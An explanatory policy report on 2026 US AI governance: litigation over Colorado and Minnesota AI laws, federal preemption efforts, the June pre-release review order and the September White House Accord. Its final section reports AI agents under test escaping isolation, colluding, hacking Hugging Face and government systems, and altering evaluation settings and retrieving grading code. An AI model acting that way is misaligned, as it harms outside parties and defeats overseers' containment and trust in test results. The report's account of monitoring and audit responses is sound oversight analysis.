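No judge decided whether the Colorado law was constitutional. On April 27 a magistrate judge approved an agreement between the parties to pause enforcement. An immediate hearing would have been wasteful because Colorado's legislators were likely to replace the law. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) bars the state attorney general from even opening an investigation into violations that occur before the court rules on a request by xAI to block the law, or in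 the 14 days after that ruling. xAI has until 28 days after Colorado finishes writing the detailed rules to make the request.

In May Colorado replaced SB 24-205 with a lighter law, SB 26-189. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026), another law firm's note, sets out the changes:

- Companies no longer have a separate duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination, although Colorado's ordinary discrimination laws still apply.
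- Businesses using the systems no longer have to write a risk management policy or complete an impact assessment.
- They must tell people before using automated tools for important decisions. Someone who gets a bad result can ask for the data, correct it and have a human review the decision.

The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the pause also covers any replacement passed in that session, so the state may not be able to enforce it immediately. The new law may end some or all of xAI's lawsuit because it removes many of the provisions the company challenged, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*.

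Colorado's legislators were already trying to change the 2024 law before Trump's order, so the order explains only part of this retreat. Governor Jared Polis, the Democrat who signed the law, disliked it enough to support the federal moratorium on state AI laws. Industry had criticized it from the start, and legislators tried to amend it in 2025. When a special session that August failed to produce an agreement, they postponed the law from February to June 2026. The lawsuit and the federal pressure probably made it harder for them to postpone a decision again.

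In August, the department supported xAI again, this time against a Minnesota ban on "nudification", the use of AI to add realistic nudity to someone's picture (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). Minnesota can seek $500,000 for each violation. xAI argued that the ban restricts speech and covers too much lawful material.

On September 4 a federal judge refused to block the Minnesota law while the case continued. *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a page on the lawsuit tracker AI Challenge Watch, explains that xAI had waited almost three months after the law passed to sue and had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. The judge also found "without hesitation" that the balance of interests favored the state, according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. The ruling left the ban in force but did not settle the free speech question.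 xAI, which had the Justice Department's support, appealed.

Neither case involved a frontier safety law. In November the Justice Department formed another AI task force to coordinate its criminal and civil enforcement. The task force will also be the department's main link to the White House group following up on the September 2026 accord, according to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026). It is unclear whether the new task force replaces the one Trump created to challenge state laws.

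### Broadband money and the missing list

Bullock thinks the order's funding conditions are the part most likely to affect state legislation. Congress created the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program, or BEAD, in 2021 with $42.45 billion to bring fast internet to places without it. In June 2025 the Commerce Department agency that runs the program withdrew approval for all the states' planned uses of the money except building networks. The money for those other uses, called non-deployment funds, may total more than $21 billion, about half the program.

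The order's funding threat was broader than the failed moratorium's. Under the final versions of the moratorium bill, a state would have risked its BEAD money only if it accepted a share of an extra $500 million. Under Trump's order, any state with an AI law on the Commerce Department's list could lose its non-deployment BEAD funds.

Congress can attach conditions to money it gives the states. In 1987 the Supreme Court allowed it to withhold some highway funds from states with a drinking age below 21, partly because the condition was related to safe travel. Congress had written no condition about AI into the broadband statute. It had given Commerce a formula for dividing the money, and Commerce would have to find authority in the statute for the new condition.

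Trump tried to link state AI laws to broadband by telling the Commerce Department to explain how differences among those laws threatened broadband construction. Bullock finds this "a hard argument to take seriously", and it is difficult to see how a safety report from OpenAI could delay cable installation in rural California.

A recent case also favors the states. The Transportation Department had tried to require states that receive its grants to help enforce immigration law. In November 2025 a federal judge in Rhode Island ruled that the department had exceeded its statutory power, acted arbitrarily and violated the constitutional limits on federal spending conditions. An appeal could still change that result.

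BEAD is harder to challenge than those transportation grants. Congress exempted decisions about the program from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute that lets courts reject arbitrary agency action. Plaintiffs suing under the BEAD statute can win only by showing something like corruption, fraud or misconduct. States could argue that these limits do not protect an agency acting outside the statute altogether, but courts accept that argument only in narrow circumstances. Bullock says "no one knows for sure" whether the administration could legally keep the money.

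A state might also give in before a court decides, because a lawsuit could delay its money for years. But this pressure would be weakest in the states with frontier safety laws. Bullock quotes the commentators Daniel Cochrane and Jack Fitzhenry, who pointed out during the fight over the moratorium that small conservative states with large rural populations need BEAD funds, while California and New York can afford to do without them. The order could therefore discourage a Republican legislature from writing its first AI law but fail to persuade California to repeal SB 53.

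The condition also depended on the Commerce list, which was due by March 11, 2026. It is disputed whether Commerce published it. AI Law Wiki's *News March 11 2026* (2026) reports that the list came out that day and called several state laws onerous. But the same site's *News FTC AI Policy Statement 2026* (2026) wrongly treats the FTC's statement as already issued. The site dates that statement to March 11 too, but the FTC released only a proposal, on July 1. The site may have assumed that agencies met their deadlines.

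Arnold & Porter's July note on Colorado suggests otherwise. It describes the executive order, the federal lawsuit and the FTC's criticism of Colorado's law but does not mention a Commerce list, although an official list condemning that law would have been obviously relevant. Commerce therefore probably missed the March deadline, and there is no good evidence that it published the list later.

Without the list, Commerce would have no "onerous" laws to attach the BEAD condition to. It is unclear whether its later guidance on BEAD money includes such a condition in another form. California had a dispute over BEAD in autumn 2026, but it concerned the state's net neutrality and telephone service rules.

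Other federal grants could still be at risk. The federal government gives state and local governments about a trillion dollars a year, and agencies have some discretion over more than a quarter of it. Trump asked every agency whether it could refuse these grants to states with conflicting AI laws, or make a state promise not to enforce such a law while it received the money. Agencies could treat a law as conflicting if the task force had challenged it, even if Commerce had not listed it. What agencies can do will vary by grant, because Congress gave them wide discretion over some programs and very little over others.

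### The FCC and the FTC

The FCC's task was the most directly relevant to SB 53 and the RAISE Act. A binding federal reporting standard for AI models could replace the states' reporting rules with weaker ones, if the FCC had the power to adopt it. Trump asked the commission only to begin considering whether to adopt such a standard. Its deadline depended on when the Commerce list was published, so it may never have started to run.

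The main difficulty is the FCC's legal authority. The commission regulates telecommunications under the Communications Act, and an AI model is not a telecommunications service. Its chairman, Brendan Carr, had said it was "taking a look" at whether the act might cover AI. Judges no longer defer to agencies on such questions, and they are suspicious of agencies that claim major new powers under old laws. Lawrence Spiwak, who strongly supports preempting state AI laws, studied the question and called the attempt "a Quixotic exercise in futility". Harold Feld of Public Knowledge, a consumer group, largely agreed with him.

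A voluntary FCC standard could still substitute for California's incident reports under SB 53, but only if the state accepted that the standard was at least roughly as strict as its own rules.

The FTC can sue most businesses that deceive customers, including AI companies, and Trump wanted it to use that power against state AI laws. The argument is that customers expect an AI model to try to answer truthfully, so a developer misleads them when a state makes it alter the model's answers, and federal law forbids misleading customers. If a company cannot obey both laws, the state law has to yield.

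Before the FTC had produced anything, Andy Jung, a lawyer at the policy group TechFreedom, warned that the agency's authority to preempt state law was limited (Jung, 2026, *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority is Limited*). The commission released its draft almost four months late, after a 2 to 0 vote. It wrote that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme" (FTC, 2026).

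The draft makes a company responsible for hidden steering of its model's answers, for instance toward an ideological aim the user did not ask for and would not expect. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026) explains that ordinary errors caused by the limits of the technology would not create liability. A developer could also avoid liability by clearly telling customers what its model is designed to do, although a sentence buried in the terms of service might not be enough.

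That last point weakens the case for preemption, because a developer that can tell customers how it has adjusted a model to satisfy Colorado law can comply without deceiving anyone. The FTC could still argue that Colorado makes secret adjustments more likely by exposing developers to liability when their customers discriminate. It raised this concern about the replacement law too, which it said "poses many of the same concerns" as the original. Arnold & Porter thinks the commission might present such pressure as an obstacle to the purpose of federal law. That conflict would be much less direct than if a state required developers to lie.

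Bullock also pointed out that the original Colorado law prohibited only "unlawful" differential treatment or impact, so it could have required a false answer only if some other valid law already did. He could not find a case in which the FTC had used its deception power to preempt a state civil rights or consumer protection law.

People who otherwise disagree about state regulation criticized the draft. Miller and Whitford (2026) reported in *US FTC proposal to preempt state AI laws raises First Amendment concerns* that even some supporters of preemption had free speech concerns or doubted the plan would work. The digital rights group EFF (2026) asked the FTC to withdraw the draft, arguing that the commission would become a judge of which AI answers are accurate enough and that it could not displace state laws Congress had left alone.

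Comments closed on July 31, and the FTC had apparently not adopted a final policy statement by December. Such a statement generally cannot preempt state law by itself, though a company fighting a state in court could cite it. It would be of little use against SB 53 or the RAISE Act, which require developers to publish and follow a safety policy but do not regulate the answers their models give.

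## The June 2026 order on voluntary review before release

In April 2026, while the Justice Department was joining a lawsuit against Colorado's AI law, other federal officials were looking for ways to examine powerful AI models before their release. On June 2, Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary review for some frontier models. He had spent his first year back in office removing federal duties from AI developers, and the order imposed no new ones. But it let the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects secret government networks, decide which unreleased models needed special attention.

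### Why the administration wanted early access

The June order was mainly a response to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April. It was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in widely used software that Anthropic gave it only to selected organizations, which could use it to repair their systems. Concern about models like Mythos led White House officials to draft the order, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, a report for the conservative Daily Signal. An attacker could do great damage with such a model, but banks, utilities and government agencies could fix many of the flaws in their software if they got it first.

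The government was badly placed to ask Anthropic for help. The Defense Department had labeled the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, as Bove (2026) recounts in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The White House had also banned federal agencies from using Anthropic's products, and was looking for a way around the ban so that agencies could use Mythos.

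Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported on May 4 that the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House's cybersecurity office, had met technology companies and trade groups the week before. The office was discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of models used by federal, state and local governments. One source told Axios that the plan predated Mythos, so the model probably sped up a change that had already begun. Officials were still divided. Economic and technology policy officials worried about delaying new products, while national security officials worried about a major cyberattack carried out with AI.

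The next day the Commerce Department announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let CAISI, its AI testing center, evaluate their models before release. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI could also study models after release and test them in classified settings. It had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. The 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continued, renegotiated to reflect Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan. Five leading American developers now had testing agreements, but Meta did not.

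The agreements followed the method the Biden administration had used in 2024. Under Trump's own Action Plan, CAISI was already supposed to test frontier models in partnership with their developers. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the agreements a sharp change from the White House's earlier approach, which is true of the politics but not the method. NIST mentioned no minimum testing period or right to delay a release. CAISI's leadership was also unstable. Its director, Chris Fall, had just replaced Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee whom officials had reportedly pushed out after four days.

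### The signing Trump called off

Trump planned to sign an order on pre-release review on May 21, and the White House invited leading AI executives to the Oval Office to watch. He called off the signing hours beforehand. He told reporters he disliked "certain aspects" of the text and did not want a "blocker" to get in the way of the American lead over China.

Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, attributes the cancellation to an overnight pressure campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, who had left his White House post by then. Sacks reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted". His role is better supported than Musk's or Zuckerberg's, because Mitchell mentions calls from Sacks and other industry leaders, and the lobbying firm BGR mentions only Sacks. Musk and Zuckerberg had a direct interest because both run companies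 that might have had to decide whether to submit models.

The text Trump signed privately on June 2 was nearly the same. BGR found two notable differences:

- The May draft would have let developers give the government access for up to 90 days before releasing a model to other trusted partners. The signed order cut this to 30 days. Some industry officials had wanted 14.
- The May draft had the agencies consult the director of NIST. The signed order has them consult the Secretary of Commerce, acting through that director, which gave Lutnick a formal place in the process.

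Both time limits were maximums in a voluntary scheme, so a developer could have offered the government two weeks under the May draft too. The shorter limit matters most to those who fear that the government will treat the maximum as the normal period and participation as compulsory. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, said this fear remained after the change. He called the shorter limit a minor win for the industry but thought Sacks had "lost the war", since Trump had signed practically the same document.

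Some officials had earlier compared their plans to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that decides whether drugs can be sold. Both the May draft and the final order ruled out that approach.

### How the review works

The review procedure is in section 3 of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Trump gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, 60 days, until August 1, to set it up in consultation with other officials.

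The agencies must first develop a classified set of tests for "advanced cyber capabilities". Secrecy has some practical value because a developer cannot train a model to do well, or deliberately badly, on tests it has never seen. The agencies can share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". But companies may not know in advance whether a model will qualify, and nobody outside the government gets to comment on the standard, as the law firm Ropes & Gray pointed out.

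The NSA director then decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser, the director of CISA and others. Biden's reporting rule had used the amount of computing power used in training, which a developer could calculate itself but which was only a rough guide to a model's abilities. The NSA's threshold should more accurately identify models with dangerous hacking abilities, including small models that are unusually good at hacking, but a developer needs the government's help to apply it.

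Only the developer can start the process, by asking the government whether a model still in development meets the threshold. Even if officials hear that a model is powerful, section 3 does not let them demand it.

If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Some news reports described this, slightly inaccurately, as 30 days before public release. If a company lets selected customers try a model for two weeks before general sale, and the government uses its full 30 days, the company would hand over the model about 44 days before the public launch. The access must come with protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property, and against untrustworthy insiders. The order sets no pass mark and does not specify what a developer should do about a bad result.

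In the last step, the company and the government together choose the trusted partners, which are meant to include organizations that can use the model to protect critical infrastructure. Elsewhere in the order, Trump told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. He also had the Treasury form a clearinghouse, later named GOLD EAGLE, to check reported software flaws and coordinate repairs. Coordination helps defenders decide which flaws to fix first when a model finds thousands.

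Early access is also commercially valuable, since a bank on the list might get a better programming tool weeks before its competitors. In the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the administration said it was "not in the business of picking winners and losers". That is hard to reconcile with helping to pick a product's first customers, even if the reason is sound.

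### The clause against mandatory licensing

Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models, so an official cannot cite it as authority to make a company wait for approval. The President gave up little by including the clause, because no statute clearly gave him the power to license AI models.

The clause limits only what section 3 authorizes. Section 5 preserves the authority agencies already have under other laws, so Commerce can still use export controls, for example. Under section 5, the order also creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court. A company that felt forced into the review could not sue simply because officials had ignored section 3(c); it would have to show that they had broken some other law. The clause also does not stop Congress from making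 review compulsory, which OpenAI recommended within days of the signing.

### Biological and chemical risks

Only a model's cyber capabilities can make it a covered frontier model. A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen, or that had dangerous skill in chemistry, would fall outside the review if it were mediocre at hacking.

The government could still test such a model through CAISI, whose remit includes all three risks, so the order did not leave biology and chemistry entirely unexamined. The two channels work differently:

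| | CAISI agreements | Review under the June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Who leads | CAISI, in the Commerce Department | The NSA director sets the threshold; several agencies designed the review |
| Risks | National security risks, including cyber, biological and chemical | Cyber capability decides which models qualify |
| Timing | Before and after release | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners |
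| Government role in choosing early customers | None announced | Joint choice with the developer |
| Penalty for refusing | None | None |

There were two reasons to put cyber first. Mythos had already demonstrated its hacking ability on real software, whereas the best trial of novices in a biology laboratory had found little benefit from mid-2025 models. Giving trusted partners early access also works much better against hacking than against biological threats. A bank can fix a software flaw in days, but a hospital can do nothing comparable to protect its patients from a new virus.

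Even so, the administration had less reason to neglect biology than those arguments suggest. Review before release is most useful when the harm would be hard to reverse, as in a pandemic. The order does not mention CAISI by name, although CAISI had more experience testing frontier models than any other civilian agency. The White House curbed CAISI's work later that month, according to Gizmodo, citing a Wall Street Journal report. Gizmodo noted that the directive came amid growing concern that AI could be used to develop biological weapons and carry out cyberattacks.

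### The framework nobody published

A White House official said the voluntary framework "was complete by the deadline", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. On August 4, White House staff went through the finished text with a group that included those three companies, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the companies agreed to the arrangement. The White House did not plan to show the text to anyone else.

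Outsiders know about the framework mostly from unnamed people who attended or heard about the briefings. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that the framework defines a covered model as one that is closed-source, has "state-of-the-art capabilities" and poses national security risks, but does not clearly define the last two conditions. "National security risks" could in principle include biological weapons, but it is unclear whether the drafters meant to go beyond the order's cyber threshold.

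Companies are supposed to submit models that are nearly ready for release. This makes the results more relevant to what customers will get, but it leaves less time to fix serious problems, and the developer's staff may have been using earlier versions for months. During the review, the models are to stay in high-security environments, with detailed records of who uses them and limits on employees' access. Nolan read the access limits as a possible restriction on the developer's own staff. If that is right, the framework would partly cover internal use, which companies' pledges have often neglected. The July break-in by OpenAI's agents involved an unreleased model.

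The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. The June order contains no such exclusion. Nolan observed that it would leave out the Chinese models Washington worries about most, from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Those companies were never likely to give an unreleased model to an American intelligence agency, and CAISI tests their models once they are public. The exclusion of American open models is a larger gap. A check before release matters more for open models because a company can withdraw a closed model or add filters to it if problems emerge after release, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. Some open-source developers were unhappy about the exclusion because they feared that customers would prefer closed models that appeared to have government approval.

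*‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Semafor reported that companies not at the briefing might not volunteer for the review because they knew too little about it.

### The September 9 letter and the official answers

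Twenty-eight organizations asked Trump on September 9 to publish the framework, in a letter led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology. Gold (2026) noted in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that the signatories came from both left and right. They included Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress, as well as Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute, which usually oppose regulation.

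The signatories argued that the public needed to know the rules because the government was gaining early access to powerful technology, and with it the power to restrict everyone else's access. They also thought a framework known only to the largest companies could disadvantage smaller and open-source developers. And Congress was drafting AI bills without knowing how the existing review worked. The signatories accepted that the government might have "legitimate reasons to withhold some portions". That makes their request reasonable, since officials could publish the steps, time limits and rules for choosing partners while keeping the NSA's tests secret.

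The White House does not appear to have answered the letter publicly. Its clearest explanation had come in August, when an official told Axios that even if things are unclassified, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Trump had ordered the benchmark classified, but not the framework.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework on August 7 under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to federal records unless an exemption applies. It sued on September 1. In *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026), the group objected that the executive branch was choosing which companies could release products and which customers could use them, without any legal authority. The President can invite companies to a voluntary review without a statute but would need one to punish a company for declining, so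 the objection depends on how voluntary the review is in practice.

Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that on October 30 the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. One is the framework itself, a seven-page document dated July 31. The government withheld it partly under an exemption for classified national security information, warning that disclosure could cause "grave damage". This seems inconsistent with the official's remark in August, though officials may have classified the document later, or the remark may have been a general one. The government also withheld the entire text, although seven pages on a voluntary procedure probably contain something safe to publish.

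Protect Democracy had also asked for the legal basis of the review. The government identified only one record on that point, a draft executive order from May 24, three days after the cancelled signing, with discussion between the National Cyber Director's office and government lawyers. The government withheld that record too. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the refusal.

### Whether a company can say no

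Formally, a company can decline the review, and one that takes part can release its model whatever the testers find. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, a note by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues from the law firm Skadden, found no penalty for declining. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, said the order was voluntary and did "almost nothing to protect Americans".

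Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute thought the more serious problem was that the review would not really be voluntary. He called the voluntary label a "continuing fiction" in June and by August was warning of a "de facto licensing regime". Levi and colleagues describe a mild version of this pressure, in which companies that stay out may find it harder to win government contracts or get early access to other developers' models. Ropes & Gray expected that participation could become the standard of care once most competitors took part.

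The order's first test came on June 12, ten days after Trump signed it. Commerce used export controls to stop Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use two new models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Fable is a version of Mythos with more safeguards for general use. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the company shut off all access that night. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, so the company could not comply by blocking access from other countries. The administration said it feared that hostile users would get past the models' safeguards.

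According to a Politico report that Bove cites, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. The requests probably came first, which would mean officials moved from asking to ordering within days. Commerce lifted the controls on June 30 after working with Anthropic on security. Anthropic promised to let the government test its future frontier models before release.

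In the week of the signing, OpenAI said it would take part in the voluntary review, as Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*. Later in June, two White House offices asked it to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of the government had "tested and approved" the model. The wording is the source's, or perhaps Axios', but section 3(c) was supposed to rule out any requirement for approval.

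OpenAI agreed, describing the limited preview as a short-term step. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), it said that government control of access should not become the "long-term default". It released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9, about two weeks after the preview began.

Thierer's account fits these weeks better than Sanders's, at least for large companies selling closed models. Commerce had just taken the best products of OpenAI's main competitor off the market, so OpenAI had good reason to treat a government request as more than a request. But the pressure came from export law and the government's importance as a customer. Section 3 added an orderly way for companies to give officials what they might otherwise demand.

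The Anthropic case is also weaker evidence of compulsion than it appears. Commerce acted before the framework existed, against models already on sale from a company that had been fighting the administration for months. Nobody has shown that it would do the same to a developer that quietly skipped the review. If companies do feel compelled, the public gets few of the benefits of a licensing law, which would normally include a published standard and a way to appeal.

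Companies kept using the process after June. Google said on July 21 that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. Most of the records that the government refused to hand over in October also concern actual reviews. Bot Mutiny counts 28 messages to AI developers between June 25 and September 17 that named trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. The government said it had derived those names from confidential customer lists that the National Cyber Director's office had received. This suggests that developers propose their own customers and officials decide which ones to clear, so the government's part in the joint choice may be close to a veto.

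No developer is publicly known to have kept a covered model out of the review, but outsiders would be unlikely to notice if one had, because the threshold is classified and the participants' names are withheld.

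## The White House accord of September 2026 and its deadlines

The review that Trump set up in June 2026 starts when a model is almost ready for release. That summer's most alarming incidents happened earlier in development, while companies were still testing their models. They led to a different kind of federal scheme, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on September 29. The companies promised to monitor their own models and to have outsiders check the monitoring.

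### The incidents of summer 2026

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR found in August that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had supposedly isolated had been communicating with one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seemed to be aimed mainly at learning how OpenAI scored the evaluation. In a statement quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI also disclosed that on July 19 five agents had run commands on its own research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

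Other developers had similar problems. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models under evaluation reached the internet and entered other organizations' systems without authorization. Meta also disclosed a testing incident. By late September, Nextgov, a trade publication on government technology, had reported that OpenAI agents had accessed data at the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission and had tried to hack the Education Department's website.

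Most government testing had addressed the danger of a person using a model to attack someone, but here the models went beyond their tests without a user asking them to. The June order did little to help with this, since it covers what a nearly finished model could do for a hacker and leaves the containment of models in development to companies.

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, called these events the most alarming run of AI safety failures yet and described the Accord as Washington's response. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, better monitoring at OpenAI would not have been enough unless someone also made the executives act on what it showed.

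### Who signed and who did not

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was the Accord's main author. According to *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026), he began thinking about a pact during a White House state dinner the week before the signing. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) adds that the dinner was for Chinese President Xi Jinping and that Zuckerberg pitched the idea there before drafting the text. The Accord went from idea to signature in about a week, which may explain why so much of it is general.

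Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, which had become part of SpaceX. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed for the company. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was speaking at its developer conference that day.

Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign. Both had signed the 2023 commitments and run large cloud businesses through which other companies use AI models. Microsoft has had a testing agreement with CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, since May 2026. Amazon is not among the five developers known to have one.

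The Accord brought in Meta, which had no known CAISI agreement, and Nvidia, which mainly sells the chips that other developers use but also trains models.

### The four layers

The document is also titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), which reproduces much of the wording. It has fewer than 400 words, according to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026), and takes up two pages including the signatures. Most of it describes what the signatories call "four layers of controls and audits".

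The first layer is a set of internal controls. Each company promises to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (how far a model does what its developer intends) in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It must also ensure that its models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. This applies during training as well as deployment, so it starts earlier than the June review or the 2023 testing pledge.

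Each company must also give an internal team the power to make sure that the controls work and that problems get fixed. An external auditor or evaluator independently assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended". An independent committee of the company's board of directors oversees the internal and external auditors and the people who run the controls, and receives reports from all of them. The committee is also responsible for making sure that the company fixes the problems they find.

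Large companies already organize their financial controls in a similar way. Managers run the controls, internal auditors test them, outside accountants examine them, and a committee of the board hears from all three. The design is suited to the kind of failure the New York Times described, because a safety team could take its warnings to the board if executives ignored them. It works only if the team can report without those executives editing the message, and the Accord does not address that.

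The outside auditor checks whether a company's controls operate as intended, but does not have to judge whether they are intended to do enough. For example, if a company designs a filter to stop 80 percent of requests for help with dangerous pathogens, the auditor could confirm that it stops 80 percent and give the company a clean report, even if a competent biologist would think the target far too low.

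This was close to the right question for the July break-in, however. OpenAI meant to keep its agents isolated and failed, and an outsider testing the isolation might have discovered that in time. The Accord is likely to be more useful against failures of this kind than against biological or chemical misuse, where it is hard to decide how much help from a model is too much.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices as models improve. They wrote that over time it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" and that they would carry out the steps whether or not they were required to. The 2023 signatories meant their commitments to last until regulation replaced them, but the Accord has no end point. It also does not commit any company to support a particular bill, or to support any bill by a set date.

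### What Trump, Sacks and Amodei made of it

Trump called the Accord "morally binding". He also compared it to a constitution and pointed out that he had signed it as president (The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*). He told reporters that he saw "tremendous self-policing" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Vice President JD Vance said that day that the administration preferred to work with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

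The Accord is a voluntary pledge. The phrase "morally binding" is accurate, but a promise that is only morally binding has no legal force. Trump's signature does not give it legal force either, because he did not instruct any agency to act. He did sign an executive order on the same day, but that order directed agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

David Sacks, Trump's former White House adviser on AI, wrote on X that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership. Basu read this as a declaration that the job was done. Amodei, who had been calling for a slowdown in frontier AI development, told reporters that the Accord was "a start". He added that the technology had "very real risks" and that how to deal with them was "still under discussion".

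Amodei described the document more accurately. It had no dates, named no auditor and did not explain what a company should do if its controls showed that a model was dangerous. Sacks was right that the companies had accepted responsibility, but several of them had already done so in 2023.

### The SI Force

At the signing, Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". On October 4 he announced the Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force, the White House task force that follows up the Accord. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists its four leaders:

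- Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who chairs it;
- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC);
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer;
- Scott Kupor, director of the federal government's personnel office and a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm that argued against state AI laws.

Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). None of the four leaders comes from the Commerce Department, which runs CAISI.

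The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Wiles had reportedly pushed for the June order's voluntary approach, according to Horizon Launchpad's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?*. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that the group would assess the technology's risks and opportunities while preventing overregulation that stifles innovation, as Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) reports.

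A State Department spokesman said that an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications. Anthropic reported on October 9 that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by government agencies, and that it had suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. In its first action, the SI Force then told AI companies to report rogue behavior by their products and fix it immediately. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, described this as a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over the companies.

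The leaders warned that they would not tolerate late reports, inadequate fixes or "a failure to take responsibility", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). They did not name a penalty, and neither the Accord nor the task force's charter is a statute that could provide one. But individual members have powers through their own agencies. For example, Ferguson's FTC could sue a company that deceived its customers about an incident. Companies also had good reason to take an official request seriously after the Commerce Department's export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June.

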